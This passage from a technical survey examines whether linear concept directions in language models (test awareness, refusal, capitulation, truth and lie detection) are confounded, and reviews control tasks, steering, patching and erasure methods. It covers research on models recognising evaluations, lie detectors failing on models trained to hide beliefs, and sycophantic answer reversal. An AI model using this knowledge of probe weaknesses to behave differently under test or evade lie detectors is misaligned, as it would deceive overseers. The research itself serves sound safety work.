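Noël then divided the variance of the scores into components to measure how much of the variation is associated with each choice in the experiment. Four scores from the table illustrate this. The smallest model scores 0.242 with the private chat and 0.170 with the agent, for an average of 0.206. The largest scores 0.188 and 0.217, for an average of 0.203. These averages are almost equal, so the model accounts for only 0.4 percent of the variation among the four scores. The two framings average 0.215 and 0.194, so the framing accounts for 15 percent. The other 84 percent is interaction, meaning that the model with the higher score changes with the framing.

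In the full experiment on the four Qwen2.5 models, differences between the models accounted for 0.8 percent of the variance. Noël calculated that a single framing pair could compare the models with a reliability of only 0.018, on a scale where 0 is useless, 1 is perfect, and 0.8 is a common standard. Unlimited test prompts would raise the reliability only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.54.

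The 0.8 percent figure doesn't carry over to other model families: the model's share was 3.2 percent in Qwen3 and 13.1 percent in OLMo-2. A small share can also mean that the models hardly differ. Averaged over all framings, the four Qwen2.5 scores were within 0.023 of each other, so even a perfect measure might have given the model a small share. The interaction between model and framing had a larger share than the model itself in all three families, which is a more robust finding.

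Details of data processing mattered too. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure that all fit a published description but differed in choices such as which layers to include and whether to drop whitespace tokens. In one analysis, the differences between these versions accounted for 27.5 percent of the variance, more than any other component.

### Word counts and shuffled labels

A more basic problem is that a classifier can sort the 400 test prompts without a language model. Noël trained one on counts of 725 words, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated the questions about testing, while "write" and "message" indicated the users' requests. Prompt length alone gave 0.595. Any direction that responds to multiple-choice format will therefore do well on this set, even if it has nothing to do with being tested.

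As a second check, Noël built directions from shuffled labels, adapting the control tasks that researchers use for trained probes. The original directions came from 204 questions, each with two different answers. Each direction is the average difference between the activations for the two answers. For the control, Noël reversed the sign of randomly chosen differences before averaging. This keeps the texts and the procedure the same but removes any consistent meaning from the direction.

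The shuffled directions reached 70 to 116 percent of the published scores for four Qwen2.5 models, each tested with two prompt formats. They score this high partly because the two kinds of prompt differ in so many ways that even an arbitrary direction partly separates them, with an AUROC of about 0.60 at a typical layer. The scoring method raises this further by ignoring the sign and taking the best of 24 or more layers, so an AUROC of 0.5 is the wrong baseline.

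The outcome also depended on the prompt format. The smallest model's published score was 0.211. Shuffled directions averaged 0.148 in one format and 0.206 in the other, so the score looks meaningful against the first baseline but not the second. One model exceeded its baseline by two standard deviations in only the first format, and two others did so in only the second. The published code contains both formats but doesn't record which one produced the results.

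With a high baseline, this test set can't show that the original directions are meaningful, though they may still be. Noël makes no claim about whether models represent being tested. One of the two earlier studies held up fairly well. Its reported correlation between score and model size across 15 models fell only from 0.60 to 0.56 when Noël subtracted the advantage of choosing the best layer. Noël could not apply the stronger test with shuffled labels because it would have required the study's original prompts and new runs of models with up to 70 billion parameters.

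### Refusal and giving in

Researchers compute the refusal direction from the difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. The best-known evidence for it is a causal experiment from 2024, in which Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single direction largely stopped chat models from refusing.

Noël's surface checks gave similar results for refusal. Word counts separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones with the same AUROC of 0.993, and length alone reached 0.80. Across 11 combinations of model and concept, covering refusal and test awareness, only three directions exceeded the shuffled baseline by two standard deviations. This is weak evidence against the refusal direction, because its AUROC was close to 1 and had little room to exceed any baseline. Noël also didn't repeat the 36 framings for refusal, so the experiment doesn't show how much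 that direction depends on wording.

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied a related behavior, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They used four kinds of objection, each worded five ways. To pass, a direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 on questions that weren't used to construct it, and it had to exceed a shuffled-label baseline. Directions passed only in the three models with more than 3 billion parameters, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.78.

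Removing the direction from Qwen2.5-7B reduced the rate of reversed answers by 4.8 percentage points, or about a quarter. The same intervention had no detectable effect in Llama-3.1-8B, whose direction had barely passed.

These directions can't depend on a single sentence, since the training examples mixed many wordings. But they may still partly encode the kind of objection the model faced. For the same question, Aamir and Bin Adil compared cases in which a model gave in with cases in which it held firm, and those cases followed different objections. Shuffling the labels within a question doesn't test for this, because it also breaks any link between the objection and the outcome.

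### What a test-awareness direction detects

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the purpose of a prompt from its format. The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four kinds of prompt: benchmark questions, ordinary user requests, such requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a dialogue benchmark. The table gives the share of each kind that a probe classified as a test.

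| Prompts | Trained on the first two kinds | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User requests | 0% | 0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0% | 100% |

The standard probe was trained on the first two kinds, and its output clearly depended on the format. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so formal language alone was not the cause.

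Devbunova concludes that the probe trained on all four kinds learned the purpose of a prompt. A simpler explanation is that it learned to recognize the one collection of user conversations that supplied all the ordinary requests, since the tests came from other sources. The opening line of a dialogue also gives a reader little reason to suspect a test. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks as tests, although a model might benefit from recognizing these tests in particular.

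Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, report some of the strongest evidence that models represent being tested. They trained probes on the same 400-prompt set that Noël used, then had a language model rewrite held-out prompts. After the rewriting, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy at stating whether a prompt came from a test fell from 57.5 to 33.8 percent, but the probes' AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above. They conclude that the rewriting disrupted the model's answers but not its internal representation. However, word counts separate the original test prompts from the non-test prompts almost perfectly, so surface cues could explain the result equally well if they survived the rewriting.

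Their steering experiment avoids this problem. They pushed the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a test-awareness direction at three layers and measured how often the model complied with harmful requests. The rate changed by 7.5 percentage points, falling when they pushed toward "ordinary use" and rising when they pushed toward "test". Random directions had no such effect. The model responds to something in this direction, but, as with other steering results, this doesn't show that the direction encodes only one concept.

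Heidari and colleagues found a similar difference between steering and detection. In six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, their direction distinguished an honesty benchmark from user conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Steering four of the models along it made them more likely to mention being tested. But across prompts, the direction's score correlated with such mentions at less than 0.19, about as weakly as random directions did. This comparison had little chance of finding a strong link, because at least 94 percent of the responses contained no sign of test awareness.

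Researchers need a label for each prompt that records whether the model identified it as a test. Donnelly and colleagues created one by training Qwen3.5-27B to add a "§" to its answer whenever it classified the prompt as a test, without discussing this in its reasoning. The symbol appeared in almost every answer to MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and in 5 percent of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Telling the model that it was in a test raised the HarmBench figure to 94 percent, and telling it that it was not lowered the rate to below 1 percent on every dataset reported, including MMLU. At least in this model, the label depended on both what the model was told and cues from the questions.

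Four directions built from explicit announcements could not predict the symbol, with median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56 across four datasets. One of them reached 0.93 on a set of reasoning problems, but the opening word of those prompts predicted the symbol even better, at 0.97. Steering with that direction still raised the rate of the symbol on HarmBench from 5 to 41 percent. Probes trained on cases where the original model had mentioned a test in its reasoning predicted the symbol somewhat better, with a median AUROC of up to 0.66.

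Donnelly and colleagues built all these directions on the original model, so changes during later training could explain part of the failure. The result also comes from a single model. Still, it suggests that a direction can distinguish being told "this is a test" from being told "this is not a test" without showing whether the model recognizes an unannounced test.

### Why truth directions can reverse on negated statements

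A language model may learn a truth direction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so tracking whether the surrounding text is true helps it predict what comes next. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data with this property. The model first memorized individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones with a linear boundary.

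It is harder to establish whether a direction in a real model encodes truth. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark studied Meta's LLaMA-2 models using simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". A direction that separated true from false statements on one topic often worked on others, but the direction for plain statements could be nearly perpendicular to the one for their negations. Earlier that year, Levinstein and Herrmann had found that another group's truth probes failed on statements containing "not".

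Marks and Tegmark suggest that a direction that seems to encode truth could also encode how closely words are associated. The two names in a true plain statement usually belong together, like Paris and France, but those in a true negated statement, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", don't. The correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability also reverses with negation. In LLaMA-2-70B, it was 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones.

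A small calculation shows what to expect. Suppose the activation is

x = Tt + bAa

where T is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, A is 1 if the names are closely associated and 0 if not, and t and a are orthogonal unit vectors. The number b is the strength of association relative to truth. In plain statements A equals T, and in negated statements A is 1 − T, so the differences of means are

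plain: t + ba

negated: t − ba

The cosine between the direction from plain statements and the direction from negated ones is (1 − b²) / (1 + b²), where b is the strength of association relative to truth. If association is three times as strong as truth, the cosine is −0.8, and the direction from plain statements ranks false negated statements above true ones. If the two are equally strong, the directions are perpendicular. If association is only a third as strong, the cosine is 0.8, and the direction from plain statements ranks true statements above false ones for both kinds. With equal numbers of plain and negated statements in the training data, association cancels out and the difference of means is t, the truth direction.

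Marks and Tegmark found that the truth directions for plain and negated statements in LLaMA-2-13B were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and aligned in later layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found the same sequence in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on plain statements had an AUROC close to 1 on other plain statements from layer 4 on, but close to 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10. By the middle layers, they worked on both.

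An AUROC near 0 on negated statements is better evidence of a confound than one near 0.5. A probe that measured nothing relevant to these statements would rank them at random and score about 0.5. A score near 0 means that the probe ranks almost all the false statements above the true ones, so it is measuring a feature whose correlation with truth has reversed.

Poulis and colleagues also compared bare statements with statements that followed the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two versions gave nearly perpendicular directions, while differently worded questions gave similar ones. Adding a question therefore changed the direction more than rewording the question did. One possible reason is that after a question, the last activation also carries information about the model's upcoming answer, which is "yes" for true statements and "no" for false ones whenever the model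 is right. This could also help explain why probes trained on arithmetic worked better on factual statements when both sets of prompts included a request for a judgment.

### Do different tasks share a truth direction?

A truth direction can also fail on a new task without reversing. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truth directions for different tasks are nearly perpendicular, and that a probe trained on several tasks still performs poorly on a new one. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports a similar result for directions that indicate correct answers to science questions, biology questions and questions about common misconceptions. In five models, no two of these directions had a cosine similarity above 0.31.

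A low cosine between two probes is weaker evidence of separate concepts than it seems, because their scores can still be highly correlated. For example, the probes (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine of 0.1. If the activations have a variance of 9 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the other two, and the coordinates are uncorrelated, the probes' scores have a correlation of 0.99 because the probes differ only along coordinates that hardly vary.

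Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, measured the similarity between probes using a cosine weighted by the covariance of the test data, which equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. This measure predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine did much worse (R² = 0.56). The result is partly to be expected, because if one probe ranks the test data almost perfectly, another whose scores closely follow it must also do well.

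Their experiments provide the best evidence for a shared truth direction. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on one of five kinds of truth (definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics) generally worked on the other four. A language model wrote most of the statements, so the true ones may also share some feature of style. But a shared style is less likely to explain why probes worked on the ethical statements, which came from an older dataset.

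The same probes did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic answers, in which the model switched to a wrong answer because the user preferred it. A simple confound seems less likely here, because Ying and colleagues compared answers to the same question after the same user biography. A probe trained on such answers detected the lies with an AUROC above 0.95, so the model's activations did encode the difference, but along another direction. Post-training seems to have increased the separation between the two directions. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

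A probe trained on all the datasets at once worked on all of them. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that a general truth direction exists alongside more specific ones. But a probe could achieve the same result by adding up several unrelated directions, one for each kind of truth. Probes failed a harder test in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, where they were trained on several tasks and tested on a new one. When used to steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers on average, while the general direction slightly reduced it.

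Some probes may fail because the model hasn't worked out whether a statement is true by the end of it, which leaves little truth information for any probe to detect, rather than because of confounds or different kinds of truth. This could explain two results from Poulis and colleagues. They tested statements about how many cities in a list were in a given country. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, and even a probe trained on lists of five reached only 0.82. True and false statements were also hard to separate when they involved harder arithmetic.

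### Lie detectors that follow something else

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested directly for confounds in eight existing probes for truth, lies and deception. They built three datasets in which truth went against a feature that usually accompanies it.

| Feature | How the test separates it from truth |
|---|---|
| Following instructions | The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The correct answer uses round ones, and the wrong answer uses square ones. |
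| Probability | Earlier examples reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more likely. |
| A character's belief | The model plays a character who privately believes something false. |

All eight probes failed at least one of these tests. The first two give the clearest evidence of confounds, because "[11]" is a wrong answer to 7 + 6 even if it follows the instructions.

The third is more ambiguous, because a probe that follows a character's belief may have found a real representation of what is true from that character's point of view. Von Klinski and colleagues rightly count this as a failure, because they want to detect statements that contradict what the model would say as an ordinary assistant, but it is also evidence that a model can represent more than one kind of truth.

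They then trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, including correct and incorrect answers that conflicted with instructions. It passed all three tests and was the best overall at detecting false statements by characters such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians. This suggests that better training data can remove at least some known confounds, but it doesn't show how well the probe would work with a confound that nobody thought to include.

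Prompted lies may also be a poor model of lies that a system has learned to tell. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors on 31 models with up to a trillion parameters. All four detected prompted lies better in more capable models. But both activation probes were much less accurate on 13 models trained to hide what they believed. The probes may have relied on the instruction to lie, which would be a confound, or the training may have changed how the models represent their beliefs. The drop in accuracy alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

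## Which checks expose a confounded direction, and which repairs work?

Researchers found the flaws in the lie detectors only when they built tests in which truth varied separately from the features it usually correlates with. Most checks don't separate the target concept from correlated features this way, so a direction can pass several of them and still be confounded.

| Check | What it can rule out | A confound it misses |
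|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out examples | The probe memorized its training examples | A nuisance that matches the target equally often in the test data |
| Control task with random labels | The probe is flexible enough to learn almost any labels | A nuisance that correlates with the real labels |
| A second dataset | The direction depends on a quirk of one collection | A correlation that both collections share |
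| Cases where target and nuisance disagree | The nuisance outweighs the target | A weaker or reversed dependence on the nuisance |
| Edits that change only the nuisance | The score depends on that nuisance | A nuisance that nobody edited |

### Control tasks

A probe can be accurate because the activations contain grammatical information or because the probe is good at memorizing words. To distinguish the two, Hewitt and Liang (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019) randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags, so "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. They then trained probes on these made-up tags, which a probe can learn only by memorizing each word's tag.

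On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. The network's accuracy on real tags is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn almost any set of tags. Comparing accuracy on real and random tags can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on the real tags at ELMo's second layer (96.6 percent), but the gap between real and random tags was larger there, at 31.4 percentage points instead of 26.0.

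The control task relies on the assumption that activations contain no information about random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after its probing method reached 74.5 percent accuracy on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. By this measure, the method was the least trustworthy in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. Activations do contain information about the random labels, because they identify the word and the word determines the label in this task.

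Random labels don't correlate with the nuisance, which is the bigger problem for detecting confounds. A service probe that relies heavily on food may be unable to memorize random labels, in which case it passes the check.

Researchers can instead design a control that preserves the link between a specific nuisance variable and the label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position, which kept the link between position and success but broke any link between success and other features. All 50 probes at the layers of interest beat this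 control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. These probes must use something besides position, though it could be another nuisance variable that differs among activations at the same position.

### Testing on disagreements

A second dataset helps expose a confounded direction if its correlations differ from those in the first. But negation is more common in complaints than in praise on most review sites, so a sentiment direction that relies on negation could transfer from Amazon to Yelp without losing accuracy.

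A more informative test uses examples that have either the target or the nuisance but not both. For a service direction, these are reviews that praise only the service and reviews that praise only the food. If the reviews praising service don't score higher, the score depends on food at least as much as on service.

But a high AUROC on these cases doesn't prove that the direction isn't confounded. The next table compares three scores, each with added noise of standard deviation 0.3. T is the verdict on the service and N is the verdict on the food.

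| Score | AUROC for service, ρ = 0.9 | AUROC for service, disagreements only | AUROC for food, same service verdict | Shift when only food changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.50 | 0 |
| T + 0.5N | 0.997 | 0.881 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| T − 0.5N | 0.902 | 1.000 | 0.12 | −0.5 |

On ordinary test data, the score that adds food looks best. On disagreements, the score that subtracts food looks best because the food and service verdicts are always opposite. Klein points out that even a score of −N, which ignores service, would rank the service verdicts perfectly on these cases.

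The fourth column reveals both errors. It shows how well the score predicts the food verdict among reviews with the same service verdict, where a clean score should have an AUROC of 0.5. This test requires no edited texts, but it can't show how large the dependence is. Without noise, even T + 0.01N would have an AUROC of 1 for food. It also can't show that food is responsible, since reviews that praise the food might also be longer.

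Disagreements may also be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to the nuisance. Kumar and colleagues adjust for this with a second classifier, trained only on examples with the same nuisance value so that it can't learn to rely on the nuisance. If the classifier under test is right in 60 percent of the disagreements and the second one in 80 percent, the spuriousness score is 1 − 0.60/0.80, or 0.25. On artificial texts whose nuisance they could edit, the score correlated at 0.83 with the effect of the edits.

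### Editing only the nuisance

Edits give the most direct evidence because each edited text can be compared with its original. Both the average shift in score and the typical size of the shifts, regardless of direction, matter. If the edits raise half of the scores by 30 percent of the gap between the target's classes and lower the other half by the same amount, the average shift is zero even though every score has moved. Placebo edits show how much rewording alone moves the scores.

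The quality of the edits limits this method. To find out what the language-model judges would miss, Klein planted known errors in edits that both judges had already accepted. Both judges then accepted at most 10 percent of texts with a reversed opinion, a changed occupation or garbled wording, but 18 percent of biographies with contradictory gender cues and 52 to 88 percent of texts with a changed minor fact. If the changed facts correlate with the nuisance, they could change a score.

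A service score that passes the test for food might also still depend on something else, such as the restaurant's price.

### Does changing the model's behavior prove that a direction is clean?

Steering shows that the model responds to something in a direction, but a confounded direction can steer as well as a clean one, or better. Suppose that u is the true service direction, v is an orthogonal food direction, and the direction estimated from the training data is u + 0.8v. Steering by a vector of length 1 in the estimated direction moves the activation by 0.78 along u and 0.62 along v. Suppose also that good food raises the model's service verdict, so that the verdict responds half as strongly to v as to u. The total effect on the verdict is then 0.78 + 0.31 = 1.09, compared with 1 for the clean direction.

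The confounded direction would score higher in an evaluation that records only the service verdict. A researcher can see the side effects only by measuring other concepts too.

*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) measured such side effects for mathematical concepts. For 12 pairs of a broad concept and a narrower one, the study steered texts about the narrow concept along the direction of the broad one. It then ran the resulting texts through the unsteered model and measured how far the scores of 136 concepts had moved. The broad concept moved more than most, but its median rank was between 17th and 48th, so many others often moved further.

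Steering along very different directions can also have the same effect. Suppose later layers ignore the third coordinate of an activation. Adding (1, 0, 0) or (1, 0, 3) to the activation then changes the output equally, although the cosine between them is only 0.32. When used to read activations, the second direction mostly measures the third coordinate, which no steering experiment could reveal. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found such equivalent directions in practice and concludes that behavior alone can't establish which concept a steering direction represents. The study did not directly verify that these directions differ only in parts that later layers ignore.

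*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports a compatible result for 36 behaviors in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Seven kinds of training prompt gave distinct directions for the same behavior, but the directions worked about equally well. Steering was more reliable when the differences between positive and negative training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups were well separated. Both properties help predict whether steering will work, but they can't rule out a confound. If every positive example were also longer than its negative counterpart, length would make the differences point in more similar directions.

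Causal probing researchers edit activations to change one concept and then observe the model. They try to measure the side effects of these edits systematically. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an intervention on completeness, how fully it changes the intended concept, and selectivity, how little it changes another one. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores. Doing nothing has selectivity 1 and completeness 0, so its reliability is 0. An intervention with completeness 0.9 and selectivity 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64.

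*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) used these measures to compare four interventions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, and its own method achieved perfect completeness. But both measures rely on additional probes, which can be confounded too. If the probe for the second concept also responds to the first, an intervention that changes only the first concept will seem to change both.

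### Patching through a pathway that is normally inactive

Patching can seem to avoid these problems because it uses activations from real inputs. To patch along a direction, a researcher replaces only the part of an activation that lies along it:

patched activation = h_B + (p_A − p_B)w

Here h_B is the activation from input B, w is a unit vector, and p_A and p_B are the projection scores of the two inputs along w. If the output changes as though B had A's concept value, w seems to carry the concept.

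*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can work even if the model normally uses a different direction. The simplest example is a network with three neurons that copies a number from its input to its output. The first neuron copies the input but has no effect on the output, the second is always 0 but has an output weight of 2, and the third copies the input and has an output weight of 1.

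| Run | Neuron 1 (weight 0) | Neuron 2 (weight 2) | Neuron 3 (weight 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along neuron 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along neurons 1 and 2 equally | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last patch produces the right output for the wrong reason. It takes the difference in the first neuron's value between the two inputs and transfers part of it to the second neuron, which never varies in normal use. The third neuron, which normally carries the number, keeps its old value.

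Makelov and colleagues report a similar case in GPT-2, using prompts that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model has to complete the sentence with the name that appears only once. They searched for directions that change the answer when patched, and found one inside a multilayer perceptron that, according to earlier work, contributes almost nothing to this task. They also suggest that this mechanism explains why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't appear to store it.

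Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. Makelov and colleagues test a direction by removing the part that later computation doesn't use and patching along the rest. They consider the original direction illusory if most of the effect disappears. Wu and colleagues show that the third neuron, which is plainly the correct direction, fails this test. With the unused part removed, patching 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8.

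That result depends on the remainder having length 0.45 instead of 1. Wu and colleagues expect the loss to be larger if the remainder is rescaled to length 1, as in the original code. In this network, rescaling removes the loss, because the second neuron becomes 1.6, the third becomes 1.8, and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. The misleading direction also passes after rescaling, so the test here rejects the correct direction without rescaling and accepts both directions with it.

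Their broader argument doesn't depend on this calculation. Activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a real representation may lie partly along them.

They also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patching directions in the perceptron layers changed the predicted name in at most 4.2 percent of cases, compared with about 70 percent for a direction in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, and one of these patches removed 46.7 percent of it. A model can lose half of a small preference and still give the same answer. In the experiment on facts, each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may have only reproduced one answer.

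The two sides disagree about whether the direction is misleading or a real but unused feature of the network, but neither claims that GPT-2 normally stores the position of the names in that perceptron. The risk is probably smaller for most concept directions because they come from the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider such effects less likely. A researcher can still check whether patching the whole component changes the output, and whether the part of the direction that affects the output varies on ordinary text.

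### Repairing the examples

The most direct repair is to remove the correlation from the training data. This works well when the problem comes from the examples, as in most of Klein's settings, but it can mean discarding most of the data. In a sample of 2,000 reviews with ρ = 0.9, only 100 reviews in each service class have a food verdict that disagrees with the service verdict. Balancing all four combinations by discarding reviews leaves 400.

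Joint regression uses the data more efficiently. It predicts the activation from the target and nuisance labels together instead of averaging each class. In the earlier model, x = Tu + Nv + noise, its coefficients estimate u and v separately, even at ρ = 0.9. The correlation makes the estimate of u about 1.7 times as uncertain as it would be with 2,000 balanced reviews, compared with 2.2 times when keeping only 400 reviews. Neither method removes the overlap between u and v.

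*ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026) applied joint regression to 256 visual concepts in a model of images and text. The typical cosine between concept directions was 0.17 with differences of means and 0.11 with joint regression. Training additional layers to separate the concepts reduced it to 0.06. With the full method, the AUROC for detecting individual concepts fell from 0.91 to 0.87, perhaps because the original directions benefited from correlated concepts. Joint regression can adjust only for concepts that have labels.

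If the problem is the wording of a prompt, averaging over many wordings should help. In Noël's test-awareness experiment, 27 percent of the variance in the directions was common to all framings. The 36 framings combine only six announcements of a test with six descriptions of ordinary use, so averaging all 36 directions would reduce the variance specific to individual texts to about a sixth, from 72 percent of the original total to 12 percent. The common share would then rise to 27 / (27 + 12), or about 69 percent. But if every announcement of a test sounds formal, the average will also contain the formal tone.

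### Selecting a better probe or erasing the nuisance first

Klein tested two repairs that need nuisance labels but no new or edited training texts. One keeps the usual probes but uses development data to select the probe with the highest AUROC on disagreements. The other erases the nuisance from the activations before training the probe.

To erase information about food, Klein compared reviews that had the same service verdict but different food verdicts, and removed the directions between their averages. Holding the service verdict fixed is essential. In the earlier model, the average difference between good-food and bad-food reviews is just v among reviews with the same service verdict, but it is v + 0.8u across all reviews at ρ = 0.9, so removing that difference would also remove much of the service direction.

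The table gives nuisance sensitivity for Qwen at ρ = 0.9, with the loss in AUROC in parentheses. In the last column, both standard and erased probes were available, and the choice between them was again based on disagreements.

| Setting | Highest AUROC | Selected on disagreements | Selected on disagreements, erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, with food edited | 0.69 | 0.54 (0.012) | 0.34 (0.007) |
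| Occupation, with gender edited | 0.22 | 0.13 (0.001) | 0.03 (0.002) |
| Sentiment, with negation edited | 0.04 | 0.04 (0) | 0.00 (0) |
| Sentiment, with first person edited | 0.17 | 0.11 (0.002) | 0.07 (0.002) |
| Toxicity, with group mention edited | 0.43 | 0.33 (0.018) | 0.15 (0.034) |

For the biographies, erasure removed most of the sensitivity to gender with almost no drawback. Gemma's results were similar, falling from 0.24 to 0.14 with selection and to 0.02 with erasure. But the repaired service score still moved by a third of the gap when only the food changed. Food may affect the activations along more directions than the class averages show, and the averages are uncertain when only 100 reviews in each class disagree.

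Accuracy fell more for toxicity because mentions of a group helped predict toxicity in the correlated test data. Part of the lost AUROC had therefore come from the confound and wasn't evidence that the score measured toxicity. When Klein used the last token's activation instead of the average, selecting a standard probe on disagreements reduced the sensitivity for toxicity from 0.67 to 0.09 but also lowered the AUROC by 0.156.

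### How erasure can damage the target

Older erasure methods, such as iterative nullspace projection (INLP), can make things worse. INLP trains a probe to detect the nuisance, removes the probe's direction from every activation, and repeats until a new probe can no longer detect it. The method relies on each probe to identify the nuisance correctly.

Theorem 3.2 of Kumar and colleagues shows what can happen when directions are removed repeatedly using probes that don't isolate the concept. Their lemma on max-margin probes implies that a food probe may give some weight to service even when food alone is enough to separate the classes. Removing that probe's direction then mixes the food and service information. If the probe gives no weight to food, the first removal damages only the service information. As long as each new probe adds a direction that the earlier ones did not cover, the activations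 keep shrinking and can eventually lose all their information.

An example with two coordinates, (service, food), shows the mixing. Suppose the food probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Removing it leaves only the part of each activation along (0.8, −0.6). A service classifier that uses only the first coordinate originally gives 1 for both (1, 1) and (1, −1). After the removal, it gives 0.16 for the review that praises the food and 1.12 for the one that criticizes it, so its output now depends on food. Removing a second, different direction as well would leave nothing.

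Kumar and colleagues tested this by applying INLP to classifiers they had trained not to use the nuisance. A correct method would have left these classifiers almost unchanged. On MultiNLI, where the nuisance was negation, INLP reduced every classifier to chance accuracy unless the labels were uncorrelated. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60 percent.

Stopping early did not solve the problem. On artificial texts in which the nuisance and the target matched 80 percent of the time, changing the nuisance still shifted the classifier's probabilities by about 25 percentage points by the time its accuracy began to drop. These results undermine amnesic probing, a popular causal test that treats a drop in performance after erasure as evidence that a model used the erased concept.

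The theorem is consistent with Klein's results because it applies to methods that find the nuisance with a trained probe, whereas Klein used differences between averages within each target class.

### What closed-form erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that replaces the sequence of probes with one formula. Its guarantee relies on the fact that a linear classifier can't predict a label better than by always giving the same answer, as measured by any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same average activation. This condition is equivalent to zero covariance between each coordinate and the label.

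LEACE whitens the activations, removes the directions that covary with the label, and then reverses the whitening. Among erasure methods that use a linear transformation plus a constant, LEACE changes the activations the least, measured by average squared distance. It removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT, while INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information.

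The guarantee covers the data used to fit the transformation and applies only to linear classifiers. A nuisance that changes the spread of the activations but not their average would remain.

LEACE can also remove the target, because it erases everything that linearly predicts a label, including anything correlated with that label. If service and food verdicts match in 90 percent of reviews, the service verdict predicts the food verdict. A perfect service score would average 0.9 among reviews with good food and 0.1 among the others, which violates the equal-averages condition.

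In the two-coordinate model, the average difference between the food classes is v + 0.8u. After LEACE removes it, the only score left in that plane is proportional to T − 0.8N. As LEACE guarantees, the average score is the same for good and bad food. But changing only the food verdict still moves the score 80 percent as far as changing only the service verdict, in the opposite direction. At ρ = 0.9, the average gap between the service classes also shrinks from 1 to 0.36.

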